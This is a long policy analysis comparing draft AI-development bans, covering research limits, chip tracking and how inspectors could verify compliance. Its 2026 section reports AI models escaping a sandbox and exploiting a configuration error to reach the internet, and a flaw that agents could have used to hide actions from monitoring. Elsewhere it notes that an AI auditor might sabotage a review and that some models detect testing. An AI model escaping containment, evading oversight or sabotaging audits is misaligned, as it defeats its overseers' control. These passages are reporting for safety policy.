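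The optimiser's inventor could also face liability under the UK bill. Efficiency is not a precursor skill, but a company might use the optimiser to train a model that is much better at hacking. The draft extends liability to anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence. The inventor would probably be acquitted, but she would have to show that she did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that she was contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

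Almost everyone wants to allow the tumour detector. The MIRI draft lists medical diagnostics among the work it encourages. Under the UK bill, the hospital might have to take some precautions, because the rules apply to anyone who develops an AI system, but the burden must be proportionate to the risk.

The US bill's pause would not apply if the hospital trained a small model from scratch. According to The Standard, the pause would forbid the hospital from fine-tuning an existing general-purpose model such as Llama 3.1-405B, which took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, however little extra training the hospital did. The treaty counts only the new training for models that already exist, so it would allow the fine-tuning without approval if the extra training took less than 10^22 FLOP.

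Chip design shows the difference between regulating a topic and regulating an objective. The treaty restricts the design of better AI chips no matter who does it. The UK bill does not restrict human engineers, but its definition of automated AI research includes designing specialised AI hardware. If a company set out to have an AI system design such a chip without human approval at each major stage, its managers could face life imprisonment.

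### Who decides what "significantly" means?

An optimiser that halves the cost of training may or may not reduce it "dramatically". Article VIII suggests that small improvements are legal, but in their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The difference matters because small improvements can accumulate. If their effects multiplied, ten methods that each saved 20% of the compute would together cut it by a factor of about nine.

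Under the draft, researchers can ask the Research Controls division where the boundary lies, and the division has to respond. Each government would also need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary. This is probably the best available solution, since no legislator can list methods that nobody has invented yet. But a researcher who asks has to reveal her idea and wait for an answer, so the system would work only if the division were quick, technically competent and trusted with secrets.

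The UK bill uses similar language with heavier consequences. An improvement in a precursor skill is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful. The Home Secretary could set numerical thresholds, but courts could treat these only as evidence, not as proof. A researcher might therefore do an experiment, discover that the model has become better at manipulating people, and learn only then that the law presumes her work was risky. She would have a defence if she had behaved reasonably, but the draft does not guarantee that taking all the prescribed precautions would protect her from prosecution.

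ControlAI's draft does include some protection against arbitrary rules. Before issuing rules on precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats they address, how each precaution helps and why they restrict no more than necessary. The explanation would have to be reviewed by the Home Secretary at least every six months. This would be demanding, because the government would have to decide which skills show that an AI system is close to superintelligence. Kanishka Narayan, a UK technology minister, said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence.

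The American bill is clear about compute but less clear about which systems could help to create superintelligence. Coding assistants help AI researchers write code, and some large technology companies already claim that AI writes a substantial fraction of theirs. The restriction would cover most leading models if this counts as help, but very few if only systems that can do the whole job without people count.

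Vague rules also discourage legal work, because careful people avoid anything that might be illegal. Some supporters of a ban may see this as an advantage. Scher and colleagues want dangerous AI research to become socially unacceptable as well as illegal, and expect most researchers to prefer a lawful career. But law-abiding academics are probably easier to discourage than members of a secret state programme.

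### Would the rules cover too much?

In a statement for ITIF (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He was responding to the announcement of the US bill, three weeks before its introduction. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families.

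An exemption for medical AI would protect the tumour detector, but it addresses only part of this objection, because Castro is mainly defending more capable AI in general. If the largest medical benefits come from general-purpose models that can read the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results, a law that stops those models from improving would also prevent those benefits. Article VIII lists scientific discovery as an exempt application, but an AI scientist useful across many fields would probably have the general cognitive capabilities that the exemption excludes.

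Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities, and they describe restricting research as controversial and normally a bad idea. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it. They think the restrictions are worthwhile because continued development might cause human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is tiny will reach the opposite conclusion, even if the drafters are right about what would be lost.

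They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it does not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. But a definition that covered only machine learning would give developers a reason to look for another route to superintelligence.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Companies now use it to make chatbots more useful. Interpretability research could have a similar effect, since researchers who learn why a model makes a mistake may also learn how to improve its performance.

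Exempting all safety research would be the simplest solution, but companies could then relabel their capability research as safety research. ControlAI's draft has no such exemption. People charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to do good, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of other research. When deciding whether someone was reckless, a court would consider extra precautions only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, not to manage the risks from it. Attempts to reduce those risks could still lead to a shorter sentence.

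Researchers who accidentally improve a dangerous AI skill would have some protection. The UK draft requires a self-reporting system so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidental results. The system would protect only those who had taken the prescribed measures. The MIRI draft would have each government set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. An interpretability researcher who found a large performance gain would report it that way instead of publishing it. She might also have trouble publishing the safety result if it explained how to get the gain.

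Safety researchers often modify a model to see how its behaviour changes, and the American pause would apparently stop them from doing this to the largest models. But Sanders and Casar also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which normally requires modifying the model. The department would presumably need an exception for this work, and it could extend the exception to approved safety research.

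Allowing such research under supervision seems better than exempting it or banning it, and the MIRI draft has a suitable category in controlled research. There is a strong reason to use that category, because blocking too much safety research would delay the end of the treaty. The treaty is supposed to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and one condition the draft suggests for lifting the restrictions is that researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

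Supervision would not settle whether AI systems should do safety research themselves. The UK draft's definition of automated AI research includes testing AI systems and designing ways to evaluate them. Someone who set out to build an AI system that did this autonomously would probably commit an offence, even if safety were the only goal. Scher and colleagues might not mind, since they call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble". A developer who believes human researchers are too slow to make superintelligence safe would see the clause as a reason to oppose the bill.

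## How well can limits on development be enforced?

Governments already have most of the tools they need to find large data centres, but they are much worse at finding small ones and cannot yet reliably check what the chips in a rival's data centre are doing. A limit on training is therefore easier to enforce against a very large run than against one slightly over the limit.

### Why control chips?

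Training a frontier model takes data, methods, electricity and chips. People can copy data and methods in minutes and store them almost anywhere. Electricity is hard to hide in large amounts, but it has so many other uses that inspectors could hardly account for all of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that governments could account for AI chips less intrusively than for electricity or algorithms. (RAND, an American research institute, released this as a working paper before formal peer review.)

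Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of them in 2025, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them. TSMC made most of these processors with a process that probably only two or three plants can run. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the processors' finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processors with data. China is building its own supply chain, but in 2026 Barnett still described chip production as extremely concentrated.

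Large numbers of chips are also expensive and conspicuous. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, not including the building or the power supply. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, mainly in the United States. Satellites can photograph these, and power companies know how much electricity they use.

### From the factory to the training run

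To check compliance with a limit on training, inspectors would trace new chips, find the existing ones, bring them into monitored sites and confirm what they are used for there. Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft treaty describe how this could work.

Inspectors would trace AI chips from the factory, following the processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Some production lines make both AI chips and smartphone chips, but inspectors could tell them apart by features such as the AI chips' large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

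The draft is stricter about chip-making machines than about chips. Member states could normally buy AI chips from each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of the machines. Chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that built its own factories and then left the treaty could keep making new chips for much longer.

Finding the existing chips is harder. Each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It could require owners to report them, search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and send the police after suspected smugglers. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They admit that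 the limit of 16 will be a challenge.

Governments would then bring the chips into monitored sites. A large data centre could stay where it is and stay privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had confirmed its destruction.

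Confirming what the chips are doing is the hardest part. Suppose an operator declares that it used 10,000 chips in March to run an existing chatbot. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to answer four questions:

- Did the chips really do this work?
- Do the rules allow it?
- Did the same chips also do something that the operator left out?
- Does the operator have other chips that it has not declared?

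Someone who wants to cheat will look for whatever inspectors are worst at detecting, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could take the operator's code, data and saved copies of the partly trained model. They would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on chips they trust and see whether the results roughly match. To look for undeclared work, they could measure the chips' electricity use, estimate how many operations it represents and compare the total with the declared work. They could also copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the operator's account.

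Companies and governments will not allow foreign inspectors to take copies of their models. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest analyzing the models in a computer room that both sides guard. The inspectors would control the machines, and the inspected party would let little more than a "pass" or "fail" leave the room.

If inspectors cannot get enough assurance in any other way, the draft treaty requires the operator to turn the chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm with today's technology that a machine has no power, but turning the chips off also ends whatever useful work they were doing.

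### Which tools exist now?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, any one layer could be enough to answer all four questions, so one layer could detect a violation that another missed. Only the three layers that depend on people are close to ready.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of what it has run | Partial versions are on sale, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them |
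| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Simple sensors exist, but the methods for interpreting them are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start soon; depends on how loyal the people involved are |
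| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted communications | In use already; other countries may not trust the findings |

The built-in security features have a poor record. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind from the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

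Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security good enough to withstand a competent state that fears getting caught would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Until these tools are ready, a treaty would need on-site inspectors.

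The layers of enforcement that depend on people work better when AI projects are large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a company that broke the rules would have to keep many people quiet. But a government that wanted to break the rules could choose a small team and watch it closely, and automation may reduce the number of people a project needs.

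### How small a violation could inspectors detect?

The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft prohibits much smaller projects. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP equals about 12,000 H100-days, and 2,000 H100s working for two months could do ten times that much, about 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore break the treaty with a run too small for these methods to catch reliably. The methods suit the American bill better because its pause starts at 10^25 FLOP.

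Measurement errors cause a similar problem inside declared data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s supplies 36.5 million H100-days a year. If inspectors can account for 99% of this using power meters, the missing 1% is enough for about thirty runs at the treaty's limit. They would need other evidence to rule those runs out, such as a whistleblower's report or a sample of network traffic.

The same meters would detect a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size assumed earlier for a superintelligence, much more reliably. Such a run would take about a third of the site's capacity for a year, which is too much to pass off as a measurement error. So the limit could still prevent runs of that size even if some runs slightly above the limit went unnoticed. However, the gap between the limit and the compute needed for a superintelligence shrinks as training methods improve.

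### Weak points

Governments cannot control chips that they have lost track of. Smuggled chips are the worst case, because they may not appear in any sales or financial record. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. The number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. Nvidia was expected to ship up to two million H100s in 2024. If inspectors found 99% of two million, somebody who brought together the missing 20,000 could still perform 10^27 operations in about 19 months.

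Hidden chips might become a less serious problem with time. If governments tracked all new chip production, smugglers could not replace hidden chips as they broke or became obsolete. But better AI methods would make each remaining chip more useful.

Military sites are also hard to monitor, because armed forces and intelligence agencies have large computers and no government wants foreign inspectors near them. The draft treaty therefore provides for more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive facilities. Yet a government that wanted to break the rules would probably do so at one of these sites. An honest government would also have difficulty convincing its rivals that its military sites contain nothing forbidden. Satellite images, power lines and purchase records could show whether a base has a large data centre, but would reveal little about what it is computing.

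In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. If they were right, a treaty would be easier to verify before governments build them than after.

A developer can also try to avoid needing a large data centre by using distributed training, in which chips at many sites train one model together over ordinary network connections. The draft treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so it would ban this above 16 H100-equivalents, but violations would be hard to detect. Eight clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, and the chips would cost about $4 million. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, a developer would need about 2,000 such clusters and $1 billion. Both estimates are optimistic for the developer, since slow connections would waste some of the chips' time.

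Keeping a project with eight sites secret seems quite possible, but one with 2,000 would be very hard to hide. Looking for suspicious buildings would not help much in either case. Tracing chips from the factory and relying on whistleblowers could still work. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. He notes that leading AI companies keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

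Finally, inspectors have to tell training from inference, because the treaty would let data centres keep running existing models. Large training runs currently need chips to exchange much more data than inference does. If inspectors made operators connect their chips with slow cables, the chips could still serve users but would be almost useless for large-scale training. Power use can also help inspectors distinguish training from inference.

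These methods may not last. Distributed training is designed to work over slow connections, so progress in it would also weaken the restriction on cables. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish training a model from using it, because a model trained this way spends much of its training time generating answers. If a dangerous model already exists, inspectors would also have to find out what people use it for. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

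### Which losses can governments reverse?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and classifies each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers get around chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; governments fail to deter or punish violations |
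| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Methods keep improving; new paradigms or more powerful inference emerge; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases an autonomous AI model |

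Three of the four reversible losses are political. For example, a frightening accident could lead governments to accept inspections they had refused for years. The fourth, the failure of chip monitoring, is technical, but governments could respond by inspecting more intrusively or turning the chips off.

Losing track of chips is worse, because neither response works on chips that nobody can find. Barnett considers widespread proliferation effectively irreversible, whereas a government that had put chips into secret facilities could still reveal them. This suggests that governments should start tracking chips before they have perfect ways to monitor them. He recommends that new chips work only if their location is verified and that small customers rent computing power from the cloud instead of buying chips, though neither measure would stop anyone from training a model today.

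According to the same table, even losses classed as "reversible", such as successful evasion of chip monitoring or a refusal of verification, could lead directly to somebody developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could repair the monitoring afterwards, but they could not be sure that they had deleted every copy of the model. The classifications are also one researcher's judgement, without estimates of how likely each loss is or how long it would take to reverse.

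### Could anyone confirm the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic also announced a pause in some of its training that month. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused again, halting reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

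If the companies' accounts are accurate, developers can identify a particular kind of training, stop it and restart it within weeks. This weakens the objection that a halt is impractical because training is too hard to separate from a company's other work. But both companies chose what to pause and for how long, so they had little reason to cheat.

No outsider is publicly known to have confirmed either company's pause while it was happening. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article relies on OpenAI for both the pause and the date it ended. Satellite images or power readings would probably not have shown whether training had stopped, because the same data centres could have been busy serving customers.

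Two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems for security weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but The Straits Times reported that the nonprofits had not verified this.

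Outside evaluators have usually had too little access to confirm that a company has paused training. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test can show what that model does, but not whether the company has stopped training others.

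In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic says some information, such as compute and training information, may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Without this sort of information, the public could not check a pause for itself and would have to rely on the evaluators' word.

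OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September.

An evaluator who can read training logs and talk to engineers could probably confirm that a particular run had stopped. However, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see and what they may tell the public. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, may also lack independence, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Apollo Research's *Principles for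 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

Even a fully independent evaluator inside a company could not rule out that the company was training a model on chips elsewhere. Ruling this out would require accounting for all the company's chips, including those it rents. Baker and colleagues recommend testing verification methods in voluntary pilot programmes with companies. A future pause would be a good opportunity for such a test. The company pausing its training could let outsiders compare its chip use with its training records and publish whether the training had stopped.

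## How could anyone check that forbidden research is not being done?

Inspectors looking for an illegal training run can start with chips and electricity, but research leaves much less physical evidence. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed less hardware than eight H100s, and an idea that nobody has tested yet may exist only in someone's notes. Anyone checking compliance with a research ban therefore has to rely mostly on people, documents and code.

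Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that forbidden research is not being done. Eight are meant to find covert projects, twelve to monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five to check what monitored chips are doing, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Several, such as teaching researchers the rules, prevent violations instead of detecting them. He leaves open which research the law should prohibit.

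Scher (2025) called this part of the plan one of its weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the MIRI treaty. He described the solution as a "kitchen sink approach", meaning that governments would try many methods and hope that together they worked.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

If only a few thousand people can do the forbidden research, governments could keep track of most of them. If millions can, they have no chance. In their notes on Article IX of the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups:

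| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of Amazon's AGI lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Six developers named 2,708 contributors to recent models; the drafters rounded up to allow for others |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
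| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies' staff totals add up to 896,000 |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Hugging Face has 8 million users; about 4.8 million people have taken one popular machine learning course |

These numbers are rough. The figure of 5,000 includes a guess for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough names to count. In his 2025 talk, Scher had put the technical staff of top companies at only 1,000 or 2,000. Conference attendance includes students and recruiters and misses anyone who already works in secret.

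Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the total number of relevant people. That is manageable for two large governments, but the number could grow, because a ban might last for decades while universities kept teaching machine learning for permitted uses.

Article IX would let the treaty's Research Controls division track where researchers work. If fifty leading researchers all left for vague government jobs in the same year, a rival state would want to know why. But a competent state could give them convincing cover jobs. Few other proposals include this kind of monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and finds it in only two, both co-written by Scher.

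### Known companies

Established developers are the easiest to monitor, because their locations are known and they have a legal business to protect. Under the draft treaty, a company like OpenAI could keep selling its existing models but could not do research to make better ones. Inspectors would have to check that the company was not hiding prohibited research within its permitted product work.

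Suppose an engineer who is working on making a chatbot cheaper to run wants to try a new training method. Under pre-registration, she would have to submit a plan first, and a reviewer or an automated classifier would decide whether to allow it. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, since someone who intends to break the rules can leave the experiment out of the plan, but they could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules. Ethics boards already review medical studies in advance, but Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster. A second review before publication could stop a prohibited result from spreading even if the first review had not foreseen it.

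If the engineer skipped pre-registration, automated code review might catch her. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would not need to see the rest, so the company could keep its trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code. They would also have to trust the AI, which might be tricked by a clever programmer or might try to sabotage the review.

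Article IX also provides for embedded auditors, supplied by the United States and China, in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from prohibited research. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor of AI research would need unusual expertise, though, and a person who can recognise an important new training method can also remember it and take it home. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing instead, because their memory could be wiped afterwards, but they do not know when such systems will be reliable enough.

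Several weaker measures could support these. Companies could keep records of their meetings, code changes and chip use for inspectors to request. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no prohibited research was under way. Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. They might work on an ordinary company, because every signer would have to be willing to lie and, if the law were modelled on the rules for company accounts, to risk prosecution. He also discusses installing monitoring software on work computers and having staff work in secure offices where personal devices are forbidden. Both would make cheating harder, but employees would find them unpleasant.

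Inspectors could also test a company's models for unexplained improvements. If the company has kept to the limits on compute and methods, its new models should not be much better than its old ones. A surprising jump would justify an investigation, but it would not prove a violation, because a new model's abilities are hard to predict. Some models can also tell when they are being tested.

The most useful check on companies may be to look for unknown methods in monitored training runs. Developers would submit all the code for a run, and reviewers, probably using automated tools, would compare its methods with known ones and block anything new that was relevant to frontier AI. This could also hinder a covert project that discovered a better method on a small hidden cluster and wanted to use it on a large one, because nearly all large clusters would be monitored. The check would not help if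 the project had enough hidden chips for the large run too.

Better training data would be harder to detect than better code. Inspectors would first have to confirm which data a company had used, and the methods for doing so need more research. Then they would have to decide whether the data counted as a prohibited improvement. Scher suggests simpler rules, such as a limit on the amount of AI-generated text. The difficulty of checking data is a serious gap if Patel and Han are right that better data has contributed more than better recipes to recent progress in pretraining.

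Research on AI chips is probably the easiest kind to control. Engineers depend on design software from three main companies, and only a few manufacturers can produce advanced chips. An engineer might secretly design a better chip, but she could do little with the design unless one of those manufacturers agreed to make it.

### Secret state projects

Auditors and code reviews do not help if nobody knows a laboratory exists. Scher would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find a competent state's secret project.

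Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. They have found secret weapons programmes this way, but AI research leaves less physical evidence, mostly chips and the buildings that house them. Article X would forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately hiding activities from them. It would also give the United States and China all the information that the treaty's technical body collects. It could not make either government share what its own spies had learned, since sharing might expose their sources.

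Whistleblowers could report forbidden research that satellites cannot detect. Article X of the draft treaty would protect anyone who reports material information in good faith, including suppliers, contractors and public officials. It would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, make retaliation a violation of the treaty, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher would add strong incentives and points to the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty omits payments, partly because governments might see them as bribing citizens to betray their country.

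A researcher cannot safely report a violation by email, even an encrypted one, if a camera is pointed at her screen. Baker and colleagues propose that states regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Inside, an employee could read her employer's declarations about her own work on a guarded computer and say whether they were true. Even if she did not know of a violation, she might notice, for example, that her team had used far more chips than the company declared.

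A state with a secret project would try not to send the people who worked on it to interviews with inspectors. Inspectors could check the people it did send against publication records and social media, and ask them questions that someone in their supposed job should be able to answer. If the state sent impostors, one of them might reveal the deception.

The number of people involved matters a great deal. If each of n people has a probability p of reporting the project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

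1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a project with 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. People do not decide independently, and a government would choose those it trusted most, so the true chances could be much lower. But besides the researchers, builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants may notice an undeclared data centre.

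Under Article IX, the United States and China would interview researchers, and a researcher's home state might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect an honest scientist from bullying, but few people would expose their government's secret project in front of one of its officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. A private channel for whistleblowers should probably be kept separate from the interviews.

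If there is credible evidence of a secret site, a state could request a challenge inspection under Article X. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the Council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. As written, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty banning chemical weapons, on which the drafters based this article, gives states no right to refuse. Second, 24 hours is long enough to delete every file, though too short to move a thousand chips unnoticed. Scher also suggests international search warrants for files and computers, perhaps approved by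 a judge the host country has accepted in advance. Researchers need to write down their ideas and results, so a surprise search might find a good deal of evidence.

### Isolated researchers

Academics and small groups working on their own have no state protecting them, so the police can investigate them like any other suspects.

Some researchers might openly publish forbidden work or organise meetings about it, and authorities could find them by reading public research. To catch those who hide, Scher proposes sting operations. An undercover officer could offer researchers a job on a fictitious secret project, or ask chip owners to rent out their chips for illegal experiments.

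None of this would catch someone who worked alone on an entirely new approach and told nobody, so the law would have to rely on deterrence in such cases. Scher and colleagues concede that a project of this kind might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

Scher's speculative guess is that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level, depending on whether people believe the law will be enforced. Even if he is right, 700 to 7,000 of 70,000 people could remain, assuming effort fell in proportion to headcount. The upper figure is larger than the estimated technical staff of all the top companies, but most of the remaining researchers would have much less money and computing power than those companies do now.

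The remaining researchers would also not be a random sample, because someone whose government secretly orders her to do the work has little reason to fear its courts.

### Why governments cannot just test everyone

Interviewing or testing all of the relevant people could flag far more innocent people than violators, even though the group is small enough that governments might try it. Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 conference attendees are doing prohibited research, and that a test correctly flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. The test would catch 63 violators but also flag about 3,500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be guilty.

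When violators are rare, even a fairly good test flags mostly innocent people, and real lie detectors do worse. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is a serious security risk. It found that a polygraph set to catch 80% of these people would flag about 200 innocent people for each one it caught, even if it were more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), a news release about the findings, said the US government should not rely on polygraphs to screen its employees.

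The same arithmetic applies to interviews and to software that scans code or messages. Nobody knows the error rates of an interview about prohibited AI research, but they would have to be extraordinarily low for one failed interview to be strong evidence of a violation. Mistakes would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were effectively suspended for years.

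Combining independent evidence helps a lot. In the example, a violator is 18 times as likely as an innocent person to fail the test (90% divided by 5%), so each failure multiplies the odds of guilt by 18. The table shows what happens if investigators pursue only people who fail every test, assuming the tests all have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Tests failed | Violators | Innocent people | Share who are guilty |
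|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63 | About 3,500 | 1.8% |
| Two | 57 | 175 | 24% |
| Three | 51 | 9 | 85% |

The drawback is that 19 of the 70 violators pass at least one test and escape detection. The calculation also fails if the tests' errors are correlated. A nervous but honest researcher may do badly in two interviews, and a trained liar may do well in both, so a second interview adds little information. An unexplained payment, a gap in an experiment log or a colleague's report would add much more.

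It also makes sense to collect other evidence first and question people afterwards. If a tip points to a group of 20 people, two of whom are probably guilty, then someone in the group who fails the same test has about a two in three chance of being guilty. The US Department of Energy made a similar change. By testing employees for a specific cause, it reduced the number it expected to cover from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people makes a failed test more meaningful only if those people were already more likely to be guilty.

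Passing a test does not prove innocence either. In the example, seven violators would pass the first test, and seven people might be enough for a small secret project. The National Research Council found that many security officials believed an employee who passed a polygraph was "cleared". The council thought Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three such tests.

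Scher argues that weak signals could still give investigators a reason to look further. That seems right if they already have a short list of suspects. If they started with 3,500 names, they would spend most of their time on innocent people, and a government could use the list to harass scientists it disliked.

### What is ready?

As with chip monitoring, tools that depend on people could be ready sooner than technical ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

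| Mechanism | Most useful against | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Secret state projects | Could start within a year |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret state projects | In use already for other purposes |
| Interviews | Secret projects and known companies | Could start within a year; weak as mass screening |
| Signed statements by employees | Known companies | Easy to start; weak against skilled violators |
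| Embedded auditors | Known companies | Common in other industries; would need AI experts |
| Pre-registration | Known companies and law-abiding academics | Exists in medicine; would need to be faster |
| Automated code review | Known companies | Exists for finding bugs; needs adapting and proof that it sees all the code |
| Checking training runs for unknown methods | Known companies, and secret projects that use monitored chips | Needs reliable chip monitoring, which is unfinished |
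| Checking training data | Known companies | Still needs research |

Before agreeing on a treaty, governments could start most of the people-based measures, such as funding a secure reporting channel or offering asylum to whistleblowers. These measures are quick to set up, but nobody knows how often they would work against a small, loyal team. The technical checks could give stronger evidence about known companies but would reveal nothing about chips that inspectors had not found.

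### The problem of hidden data centres

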